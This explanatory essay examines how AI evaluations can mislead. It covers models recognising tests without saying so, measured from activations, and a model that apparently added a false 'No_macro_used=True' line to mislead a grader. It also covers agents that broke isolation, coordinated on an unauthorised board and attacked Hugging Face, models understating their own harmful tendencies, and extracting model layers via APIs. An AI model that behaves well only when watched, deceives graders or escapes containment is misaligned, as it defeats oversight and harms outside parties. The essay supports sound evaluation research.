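The changelog of the *System card* for Claude Opus 4.6 reports small corrections to two scores. When several copies of the model worked together, an improved cheating detector flagged 11 answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and reran those questions, and the model still got eight right. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For a single copy, the detector found three more such answers, which Anthropic marked wrong without a rerun, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. Each drop equals about three questions in 1,250. Some of the flagged answers may not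 have involved recognising the test, since a model can also find a leaked answer in an ordinary search.

An evaluator who saw only the model's final answers would have marked them correct. To catch the problem, the evaluator needed a record of the model's searches and written reasoning, and had to know that the model could reach the answers, but did not need access to the weights.

### Models that mention the test

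Anthropic also counts how often its models mention that they are being tested. In one evaluation, a simulated task tempts the model to take unauthorised destructive actions, but the model does badly if it gives up too early. Anthropic's Transparency Hub reports that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts, compared with roughly 1% for Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

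Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, simulated the tool results, and inconsistencies in the simulation triggered most of these remarks. The 9% therefore depends partly on how convincing the simulation was. Anthropic might have got a lower figure by improving the simulation, without changing Opus 4.7.

A low rate of such remarks can also mislead. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, draw attention to a comparison that the UK AI Security Institute made between two versions of Claude:

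| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being tested without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Judging by the transcripts alone, the newer model recognised far fewer tests, but the institute found the opposite when it asked directly. The question may have made Opus 4.6 consider for the first time that it was being tested, so the 45.5% does not show how often it recognised a test while working on it.

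### Reading recognition from activations

To look for recognition during the task itself, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translated Claude Opus 4.6's activations into English. They made two further copies of the model. One copy receives the activations from a single point in the original model's processing and writes a description of them. The other reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training pushes both copies towards a low average value of

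‖h − R(z)‖²,

where h is the original list of activations, z is the description, and R(z) is the reconstruction. The researchers measured success by the share of the variation in h that the reconstruction captures. This share is 0 for a system that always guesses the average activations and 1 for a perfect one, and theirs reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description that allows a good reconstruction should contain much of the information in the activations. But the training doesn't require descriptions to be true, and they often include invented details. One description of a poem about a rabbit quoted a line about a white jacket that does not appear in the poem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found general themes more reliable than specific claims, especially themes that recurred at several points in the same passage. They could check claims about the text but not claims about what the model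 had inferred from it.

#### How they counted

For each transcript, the researchers picked 50 tokens at random from the model's responses and translated the activations at each one into a description. A language model then judged whether each description referred to being tested. If any of the 50 did, the researchers counted the transcript as showing recognition. Two of them graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97%.

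Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, the model showed signs of recognizing that it was being tested. The rate was 16% in a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while programming, such as deleting important files, although the model never mentioned being tested. It was under 1% in real conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. The signs also appeared in 2 of 50 internal programming sessions at Anthropic, both of which were about designing evaluations.

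The rate was above 5% in ten of 16 tests, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. Some descriptions of SWE-bench problems named the benchmark. This fits OpenAI's evidence that leading models had seen the benchmark's material in training, and suggests that contamination can help a model recognise a test as well as answer it.

#### Why this required access to the model

A customer sees the same text whether or not the activations contain signs of recognition. The researchers needed access to the activations, and also to the weights, because both translators start as copies of the model under study. Anthropic has released its code and some ready-made translators for open models, so outsiders can try the method, but they cannot repeat the measurements on Claude.

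With that access, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could test whether their measure changed as expected. The rate was higher in tests than in real use. It rose in all six tests they tried when they pushed the model's activations towards those produced by a statement that it was being tested, and fell when they pushed the other way. They also had Claude rewrite the questions of 11 tests to sound more natural. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry problem became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Signs of recognition became less common in several of the rewritten tests and more common in none.

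The 26% is still not an estimate of how often the model took the task for a test. If each description independently had a 0.6% chance of mentioning one, the chance of at least one mention among 50 would be

1 − 0.994⁵⁰ ≈ 26%.

With ten descriptions per transcript, the same model would get about 6%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the choice of 50 arbitrary and recommend using the rates only to compare one test or condition with another. The method can also miss cases where the model recognises that it is being tested. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the method found fewer such cases than were visible in the transcripts. The model's remarks about being tested filled only a small part of a long response, and even the descriptions of neighbouring tokens showed no sign of them. In other transcripts of the same test, the model mentioned no suspicion,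 but a description of its activations read: "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

#### Signs that the descriptions matter

One experiment suggests that the descriptions capture information that affects what the model does. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions showed that a grading program would reward even ones. It almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the description at one token, changing the reward for even numbers to a penalty. They converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did when they added a random change. Its behaviour here was sensitive to the exact prompt, so the result is suggestive at best.

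Anthropic also found signs of unspoken reasoning about grading in Claude Mythos Preview. In one training task, the model used a macro, a kind of programming shortcut, although the instructions forbade macros. It then added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its program. Anyone reading the program could have caught this, but the descriptions suggested that the model had added the line to mislead a grader.

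In another case, researchers could not explain a model's behavior from its internals alone and had to search its training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it had taken the user for a native speaker of that language, often before anything in the prompt could have justified the guess. Researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

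### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test affects a safety result only if the model then acts differently. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined this by altering the reasoning that models write before they act. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the models took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed reasoning about being tested, and fewer when the researchers added it. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is better evidence of causation than a correlation between suspicion and good behaviour.

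OpenAI and Apollo also trained models not to scheme. The training reduced covert actions, but the models became more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising tests. Suppose that a model acts covertly in 10% of runs in which it doesn't suspect a test and in none of the others. If training raises the share of runs in which it suspects a test from 10% to 60% and changes nothing else, the measured rate of covert action falls from 9% to 4%. Users who never arouse its suspicion would see no improvement. The real training may have done much more good than in this invented example.

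Other researchers have found smaller or less consistent effects. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which adding or removing remarks about a test barely changed open models' answers. In another, the effect varied in direction as well as size.

#### Thirty-seven open models

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested how well 37 open models, mostly much smaller than the leading commercial ones, could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. They scored this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test is rated more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen ordinary conversation. Guessing gives 0.5. Of the 37 models, 24 did better than chance, and the best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Training to follow instructions improved the score more than greater size did.

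Much of this apparent skill came from the format of the prompts. A multiple-choice question looks like a test whoever sends it, so the researchers used prompts that presented both test questions and ordinary requests in benchmark format and in casual language. The best score fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508 because it labelled nearly everything in benchmark format as a test.

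The same doubt applies to the signs that Claude recognizes tests. Rewriting a chemistry problem as a message from a colleague makes it more realistic and also removes the benchmark format, so the drop in the measured rate does not show which change caused it. The cause may not matter for many safety claims, since the Evaluation Differential is the same size whatever causes it. But it matters to test designers, because a telltale format is much easier to remove than every other sign of a test.

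Nayan and colleagues also measured whether the wording around a harmful request affected how often models complied. They gave 35 models requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, in their original form and with four kinds of added wording. Another language model judged the replies. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the requests in their original form, 13.2% when the prompt warned that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it described the situation as real.

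The warning about a grader and the statement that the situation was real each made the models more cautious, by almost the same amount. If the models had behaved well only under observation, the warning should have made them much safer than the statement did. Nayan and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores tend to overstate how safe a model is in use, but this comparison doesn't support that conclusion. Neither does their experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, in which pushing the model's activations towards "evaluation" made harmful requests succeed 7.5 percentage points more often, and pushing them towards "deployment" made such requests succeed less often.

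Their results more clearly support a narrower claim, that wording can change the outcome of a safety test. Of the 140 combinations of model and added wording, 21 produced a statistically significant change. Presenting the situation as hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points. When the researchers identified refusals by keywords instead of using a language model, only one of the 140 changes was significant, so keyword matching alone would have missed nearly all of these effects.

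The researchers then checked whether six measures of test recognition and its effects were correlated. Only one of the 15 correlations was significant. Models that were better at recognising tests were influenced less by the wording of harmful requests (ρ = −0.79), even after the researchers controlled for model size. The ability to recognise a test did not correlate significantly with the ability to recognise one without help from the format, or with how clearly the activations distinguished tests from ordinary use. A single "awareness score" would therefore be hard to interpret.

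#### A label for unspoken recognition

All these measurements are weakened by the fact that nobody knows whether a model recognised a particular prompt as a test. To address this, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised a test, and to leave any mention of the test out of its reasoning. They then used the sign as a label for checking other methods.

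They first needed to show that the sign meant what they intended. The table gives the share of answers with the sign on two knowledge benchmarks, on the harmful requests of HarmBench, and on WildChat, a collection of real conversations:

| Prompts | Nothing about testing | Statement that this is a test | Statement that this is not a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.5% |
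| HarmBench | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

The sign responded strongly to a plain statement about testing. Without one, it mostly depended on whether the text looked like exam questions, and it appeared more often in real conversations than in a safety benchmark. The sign is therefore better suited to studying whether models recognize exams than whether they recognize safety tests.

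Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. They used ten probes, the Jacobian Lens (which converts activations into likely words), and copies of the model trained to answer questions about activations. They built every method on the original model, so none had learned what the sign meant. Across four sets of prompts, the best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661, the best version of the lens 0.717, and the best trained copy 0.632. On a set designed to trigger recognition, all three were close to chance.

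These are the best results from many combinations of method and position, so an auditor who had to choose in advance would probably do worse. An auditor could, however, adapt the methods to the trained model, which the researchers deliberately avoided. They also did not test the natural-language descriptions that Anthropic used. Their findings are compatible with Anthropic's, because a method can be too unreliable to judge a single prompt and still show that recognition is more common in one large group of prompts than in another. But given these findings, it is unsafe to clear a particular transcript because an internal detector found nothing.

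### GPT-4o's flattering update

Test results can mislead even when the model doesn't recognise the test. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

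OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

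The missing information was about the model's behaviour, so black-box testing could have supplied it. A tester could have given the old and new versions the same bad plan and compared their replies. OpenAI's small trial avoided an artificial setting by using real users, but it measured whether they liked the answers, and flattery can make people like an answer.

When OpenAI trained the GPT-4o update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. An auditor who knew about the new reward would have had an obvious reason to look for flattery, which a description of the model's layers would not have provided.

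Even a test for sycophancy could have missed some of it. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute found that measured sycophancy differed by 24 percentage points between prompts written as questions and prompts written in other forms. A developer who tested only the form that elicits less sycophancy could unintentionally get a much more favourable result, even if the model did not detect that it was being tested.

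### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, while OpenAI was evaluating their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them.

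METR investigated the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation from each other, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than steal the answers.

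The most important missing fact was whether the agents could reach outside systems or communicate with one another. Anyone relying on their isolation had to know this, and no score on a hacking exercise would reveal it. The weights wouldn't either, because a model that is harmless in a sealed environment can be dangerous in one with a way out. An outside inspector would have needed details of the network and its permissions, and preferably would have been allowed to try to break out. Monitoring mattered too, since nine days passed between the start of the attack and OpenAI's discovery that its agents were probably involved.

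Communication between the agents also undermined the evaluation. When agents can share discoveries, one agent's success may produce hundreds of others, so the results no longer show how well an agent performs alone. Testing a single agent, however, can't show what a large group will do.

The agents' behaviour and internals were also relevant. A realistic test in a properly sealed environment might have revealed their propensity to attack an outside company, and their activations might help to check METR's account of what they were trying to achieve. But OpenAI could have prevented this particular attack by isolating the agents properly, even if it had known nothing about their behaviour or internals.

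### GPT-6.1 Astra

Behavioural testing seems to have worked as intended for GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release to the public in October 2026. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the release after internal safety tests in which the model did not reliably keep to authorised actions.

OpenAI did not need to inspect activations to draw this conclusion. The result would be alarming even if the model had recognised the test, since it would then have misbehaved while suspecting it was being watched. The possibility that a model recognises a test without saying so mainly casts doubt on results in which it behaves well.

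As with GPT-4o, the missing fact was about behaviour, but this time OpenAI had a test that revealed it. The company also acted on the warning, whereas in 2025 it had released the GPT-4o update despite hearing its testers' doubts. Better evidence was therefore only part of the difference between the two cases.

There is little public evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra. The reported finding doesn't show how often the model exceeded its authority or how closely the tests resembled ordinary use, so outsiders cannot estimate how much harm the decision prevented. One success also doesn't show how many faults the same tests would miss.

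OpenAI might now train the model to stay within its authority and test it again. A pass would be harder to interpret than the failure, especially if the new training used tasks similar to those in the tests. The model might have learned to respect limits in general, or only in situations that resemble those tasks. OpenAI and Apollo faced this ambiguity when their training against scheming both reduced covert actions and increased the models' awareness of being tested. To find out which the model had learned, OpenAI would need new tests that differ from the training tasks, and records of the model's behavior in limited use.

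## What a model's outputs reveal about its size and design

Outsiders can't compare OpenAI's new tests with its training tasks, but they can infer some other withheld facts from a model's outputs. Researchers have had most success estimating a model's size and checking whether an online service runs the model it advertises.

### How output scores reveal a model's width

A language model's last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the model's probabilities for the next token come from these scores. The layer calculates the scores as W·g, where W is its table of weights and g is a list of activations much shorter than the vocabulary. The length of g is the model's hidden dimension, or width.

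Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden dimension of two. Each score is then a weighted sum of two activations. If the five pairs of weights are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 3), three prompts might give:

| Prompt | Activations (the tester can't see these) | Scores for the five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 2, 1, 3, 3, 1 |
| B | 1, 3 | 1, 3, 4, −1, 8 |
| C | 3, −1 | 3, −1, 2, 7, −6 |

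The scores for C are twice the scores for A minus the scores for B. The scores for any other prompt would also be some combination of those for A and B, because two activations can vary in only two independent ways. A tester who saw enough lists of scores could therefore work out that the width is two, even though each list has five numbers.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) applied this principle to real models. For an open model of width 2,048, new prompts stopped producing independent lists of scores once there were about 2,048 such lists. The method measured the width to within one dimension for five of six open models. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a nominal width of 768 but a measured width of 757. The researchers showed that it effectively uses only 757 dimensions, so its outputs were more informative than its published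 design.

For less than $20, researchers confirmed that OpenAI's ada and babbage models had widths of 1,024 and 2,048, and recovered the whole last layer of each, up to a mathematical transformation. Finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo cost less than $200, and they estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI approved the extraction of the ada and babbage layers in advance, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards.

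The method relied on interfaces that returned some token probabilities and let users adjust token scores, which is more than strict black-box access. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the method or make it more expensive. Width is only a rough guide to size, because models of equal width can have different numbers of layers.

### Estimating the number of parameters

A model's speed and price are also clues to its size, since larger models are slower and more expensive to run. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (2024), Epoch AI argued that GPT-4o was too fast to be as large as GPT-4. It estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters, but warned that this could easily be off by a factor of two. Such estimates depend on the company's hardware, its profit margin and the number of requests it processes at once, none of which outsiders know for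 certain.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, instead estimated size from how many obscure facts a model can recall. A model can work out a sum, but it can't work out when a minor museum opened, so it must have stored the year in its weights. Li put about 1,300 questions to 93 open models of known size and fitted the line

A = α log₁₀ N + β,

where A is the model's accuracy and N is its number of parameters. The slope α was 0.159, so a model ten times as large scored about 16 percentage points higher. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li reads the line backwards from its accuracy.

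When Li estimated each open model's size from the other 92, the median error was a factor of 1.48. The 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of about 3.2 in each direction. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. This interval may be too narrow, because very few open models are large enough to test whether the linear fit holds above one trillion parameters.

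Refusals can distort the estimate much more. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which on Li's line corresponds to a more than twentyfold difference in size. Li attributes most of the gap to Sonnet 4's caution. In one difficult group of questions, it refused 85%, compared with 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Li therefore treats the estimates for models that often refuse as lower bounds.

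The first version of Li's paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that the code raised negative scores to zero, although the paper said otherwise. This helped small models, which lost more points for wrong guesses. They also judged about 9% of the questions ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, which they did not consider reliable either.

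Li replied that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models" and later published the revised version with the wider range. A good fit to open models had not been enough to choose between scoring rules. In Li's comparison, the original rule explained 92% of the variation among open models and gave an estimate of 8.8 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, while the corrected rule explained 78% and gave an estimate of 1.9 trillion.

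In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) aimed only to find lower bounds on a model's size. He tested how well models could predict the next word in passages from 37 famous texts, such as *Hamlet* and the Bible. Nearly every developer's training data includes these texts, so Nikolić assumes that differences in recall mainly reflect size. For 19 open models that use all their weights for every token, the estimates were always within a factor of two of the true size.

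Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their weights for each token. Nikolić's lower bounds were correct for all 16 open models of this kind, but ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. The two methods give very different impressions of closed models:

| Model | Nikolić's lower bound (billions) | Li's estimate and 90% interval (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 111 | 2,200 (677 to 6,900) |
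| GPT-5.4 | 111 | 1,100 (334 to 3,400) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 405 | 766 (240 to 2,500) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 | 1,600 (503 to 5,100) |

The figures don't contradict each other, since a model can be much larger than its lower bound. For the same reason, the equal bounds for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 don't establish that OpenAI has a strict limit on size, as Nikolić suggests. Four open mixture-of-experts models with between 397 billion and a trillion parameters also had a lower bound of 111 billion.

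Ordinary capability scores are a worse guide to size. Li found that among open models of equal size, scores on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, rose by about two points a month as newer models came out. A closed model may therefore score high because it is recent rather than because it is large.

Wrong answers can also show whether two models are related. Independently trained models rarely invent the same wrong answer to an obscure question, whereas models with the same weights do so on 30–55% of the questions they both get wrong. Between successive models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the rate was below 10%, which Li takes as a sign of new training runs or substantially changed base models. An assessor might use such a low rate to question a claim that a new model is safe because it closely resembles an older one. But each of these comparisons rests on 11 to 48 shared errors, and outsiders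 can't confirm the result.

### Checking which model is answering

A safety result applies only to the model the testers examined. Many customers use a model through another company, which could save money by substituting a cheaper model or by quantizing the original (storing its weights less precisely). Either change could affect how the model handles dangerous requests, and the original developer's system card would not show the effect.

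*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test of whether a service's replies follow the same distribution as those of a trusted copy of the model. An auditor sends the same prompts to both, then compares how similar the replies are within each collection with how similar they are across the two. The auditor repeatedly shuffles the replies between the collections to see how large a difference would arise by chance.

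According to Li, the test used about ten replies per prompt and showed that 11 of 31 services offering Llama models did not match Meta's published weights. Quantization and differences in software can also change the replies, so the mismatches do not prove that the companies were deceiving anyone.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found serious weaknesses in the method. It detected quantization of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually only about 5% of the time. It also did no better than chance when a provider substituted another model for only 20% of requests. If R is the distribution of the substitute's replies, then

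Q = 0.8P + 0.2R, so Q − P = 0.2(R − P).

The difference the auditor must detect is therefore only a fifth as large as with full substitution. False alarms were also a problem because the same model could give noticeably different replies on different services.

A dishonest reseller might also recognise an auditor's prompts and send only those to the advertised model. The test in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) allows for this by comparing the answers to each prompt separately and then combining the p-values. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two models were the same. For m prompts with p-values p₁ to p_m, the combined statistic, with equal weights, is

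T = (1/m) Σ tan((0.5 − p_j)π).

Suppose 19 of 20 prompts give p = 0.5 and one gives p = 0.0001. The average p-value is an unremarkable 0.475, but T is about 159, which corresponds to a combined p-value of about 0.002. A single prompt that the reseller failed to recognise can therefore reveal the substitution, but the test would not detect it if the reseller recognised all of them.

*API-TAIL* (2026) uses ordinary-looking prompts, which should be harder to recognise, and needs only one reply to each. It calculates how likely each reply would be under the claimed model, adjusts for temperature (the setting that controls how randomly tokens are chosen), and then counts the surprisingly unlikely parts. Its limits allow for a range of legitimate software and settings, which addresses the false alarms Cai and colleagues found.

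The auditor still needs a trustworthy reference for comparison. Anyone with suitable hardware can produce one for an open model by running it, but only the developer can supply one for a closed model. Safety testers with early access could keep samples of a model's replies and compare them with the released version's. A mismatch would be a reason to repeat the safety tests, but a match would be weaker evidence because it could not rule out a backdoor.

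### Asking the model about itself

If models could describe their own tendencies accurately, an assessor could ask them about situations that are too rare or expensive to test. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) examined whether models can do this, using nine behavioural evaluations and 12 model configurations from six developers. The configurations include three leading models, each with and without written reasoning.

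Each evaluation measured how often a model showed a particular behavior under different conditions. The sycophancy evaluation, for example, measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer in each exam subject when the user objected. The researchers then asked the model to predict its own rates and calculated the correlation r between the predicted and actual rates. A model that predicted the same rate for every condition scored zero, as Llama 3.3 70B did when it predicted that it would give way 0% of the time in every subject.

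A positive correlation alone would not demonstrate self-knowledge, because a model might be answering from general knowledge of how AI systems usually behave. The researchers therefore asked the models the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". They also tried predicting each model's behaviour from the other models' answers and from those models' measured behaviour.

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
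|---|---|
| Description of the situation, asked about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation, asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| Its own past results, asked about itself | 0.19 |
| Its own past results, read by a different model | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions, asked about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions, other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |
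| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Models' descriptions of themselves barely predicted their behaviour. Predictions improved with more information, but a different model could predict a model's behaviour from its past results better than the model itself could. When self-predictions were based on the exact test questions, they correlated almost as strongly with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with the model's own (0.27).

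These results would mean little if all the models behaved alike, since there would be nothing distinctive for each to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the distinctive share of the reliable variation as

1 − (r_pool/c)²,

where r_pool is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average of the others, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. The share was only about 0.04 for exam performance, but about 0.97 for following company policies as an agent. There, models differed a great deal, yet self-reports had a correlation of just 0.01 with behaviour.

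Models also showed a bias in their own favour. The rates they gave for harmful behaviours were 15 percentage points lower when they were asked about themselves than about AI agents in general. Assessors should therefore give little weight to a model's statement that it would not do something harmful.

Leading models' self-reports were not detectably better than smaller models', although the margin of error allows for a modest improvement. Training models on records of their own behaviour improved some predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so the models were partly describing their earlier behaviour. The study can't show whether the poor answers came from ignorance or deliberate misreporting. When models saw the exact questions, their self-predictions added a little to what other models' behaviour already showed, with a partial correlation of 0.12.

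### What an assessor can use

Checking a model's identity is the most useful of these methods for safety, because it can show that earlier test results may no longer apply. Estimating its size is less useful, since even an exact parameter count would not reveal how much computation went into training, and the developer could state the size in one line. None of these methods would have uncovered the reward for users' approval that helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. A model's own account of itself is also a poor substitute for testing what it does.

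## What evaluators and regulators are shown

If developers published a model's size, outsiders would not need to infer it from the model's mistakes. Since 2023, a group of academic researchers has tracked how much the makers of foundation models (general-purpose models such as GPT-4) disclose. The latest results are in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

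### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The index awards a company one point for each of 100 items of information it discloses about its main model. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, reported on their own disclosures. The researchers compiled reports for six others, including Anthropic and xAI, from public documents. Two researchers scored each item independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

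The final average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba fell in between, with an average of 36. Companies disclosed least about how they had built their models:

| Subject | Items | Average score | Share of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the model: data, computation, methods, cost | 34 | 9.2 | 27% |
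| The model: design, access, evaluations, release | 30 | 13.8 | 46% |
| Use: customers, policies, monitoring, accountability | 36 | 17.8 | 49% |

A few very open companies raise the average score for the items on building the model. The median company scored only 6 of those 34 points. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI scored at most three each, and Mistral and Midjourney scored none. Nine of the 13 companies named the supplier of their computing power, the only item in this group that a large majority disclosed.

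Companies also score poorly on disclosing architecture. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), six companies, including OpenAI and Google, scored zero for basic model information. This score is a little harsh, because one item covers input and output types, size, components and architecture, and a company that discloses only some of these gets no points for that item.

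The previous edition scored these facts separately. GPT-4's entry, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), shows what OpenAI had and had not disclosed:

| Information about GPT-4 | Point | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Types of input and output | Yes | Text and images in, text out |
| Model size | No | Withheld |
| Architecture | No | Withheld |
| Training computation | No | Withheld |
| Size and sources of the data | No | Withheld |
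| Stages of training | Yes | Described in outline |
| Capability evaluations | Yes | Results on many public benchmarks |
| Evaluations of unintentional harm | No | Too little detail about the prompts |
| Evaluations of intentional harm | No | Neither quantitative nor rigorous enough |

OpenAI also got points for using outside evaluators and for publishing capability results that others could reproduce. The best-documented evidence about GPT-4 therefore concerned its capabilities. The assessors did not consider the evidence about harm rigorous enough for a point.

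The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but this overstates the decline in openness. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 items and left only nine unchanged. They also made some items stricter. For example, a company now has to publish its code and prompts before an evaluation counts as reproducible. Fewer companies cooperated too, and those that write their own reports tend to score higher. Some disclosures did disappear. AI21 Labs reported in 2024 that training its model had taken 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, but gave no figure in 2025.

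The most important gap for anyone interpreting benchmark scores is information about contamination. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Publishing the weights does not fill this gap. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let people download their models, which reveals the architecture and size, but the three companies averaged only 30 points.

System cards describe training data in very general terms. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking mentions public internet data, material from partners, and information from users, trainers and researchers. OpenAI named fewer kinds of source for GPT-4, but a reader still can't tell from the newer card whether a particular test was in the data.

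The index measures disclosure, not safety. Every item counts equally, so a company gets as much credit for publishing its organisation chart or water use as for reporting benchmark contamination. The index also counts mainly public information, and evaluators sometimes see more.

### What outside evaluators can use

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that most outside assessments rely on public information and products. When a developer gives evaluators more access, it usually does so under a private contract and can influence what they examine, when they examine it and what they publish.

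Charnock and colleagues divide evaluators' access into three levels and match these to standards in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code requires "appropriate" access without precisely defining the term, so the match is their interpretation.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "best practice" | Queries, including to versions without refusals or filters; the chain of thought | Topics left out of the training data; system prompt; statements about the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
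| 2, "state of the art" | Also fine-tuning, token probabilities and control of sampling | Also the methods behind the developer's tests, and more detail about the product's settings | At least 20 business days |
| 3, "more innovative" | Also activations, gradients and fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator chooses | Also a breakdown of the training data, and full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

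The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning through a developer's interface as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues classify it as a white-box technique.

Access to token probabilities saves evaluators a great deal of work. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of giving a dangerous one-word answer. An evaluator who sees only replies would need about 9,900 replies (0.01 × 0.99/0.001²) to estimate that chance with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. With token probabilities, the evaluator could read it from a single query. Longer answers take more work because the same dangerous advice can be worded in many ways.

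As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried level 3's white-box access on a closed model. No leading company appeared to have revealed more about its training data than level 1 requires. Charnock and colleagues relied on public information, so private arrangements may have gone further.

Evaluators often had much less time than even level 1 allows. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week. An evaluator can run existing tests in a week, but has little time to write new ones, fix faulty ones or investigate surprising results. If a review takes longer, the developer may change the model before release, leaving the evaluator with results for an outdated version.

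METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series. METR can test a publicly available model without the developer's permission, but it then has no private information about how the developer trained it.

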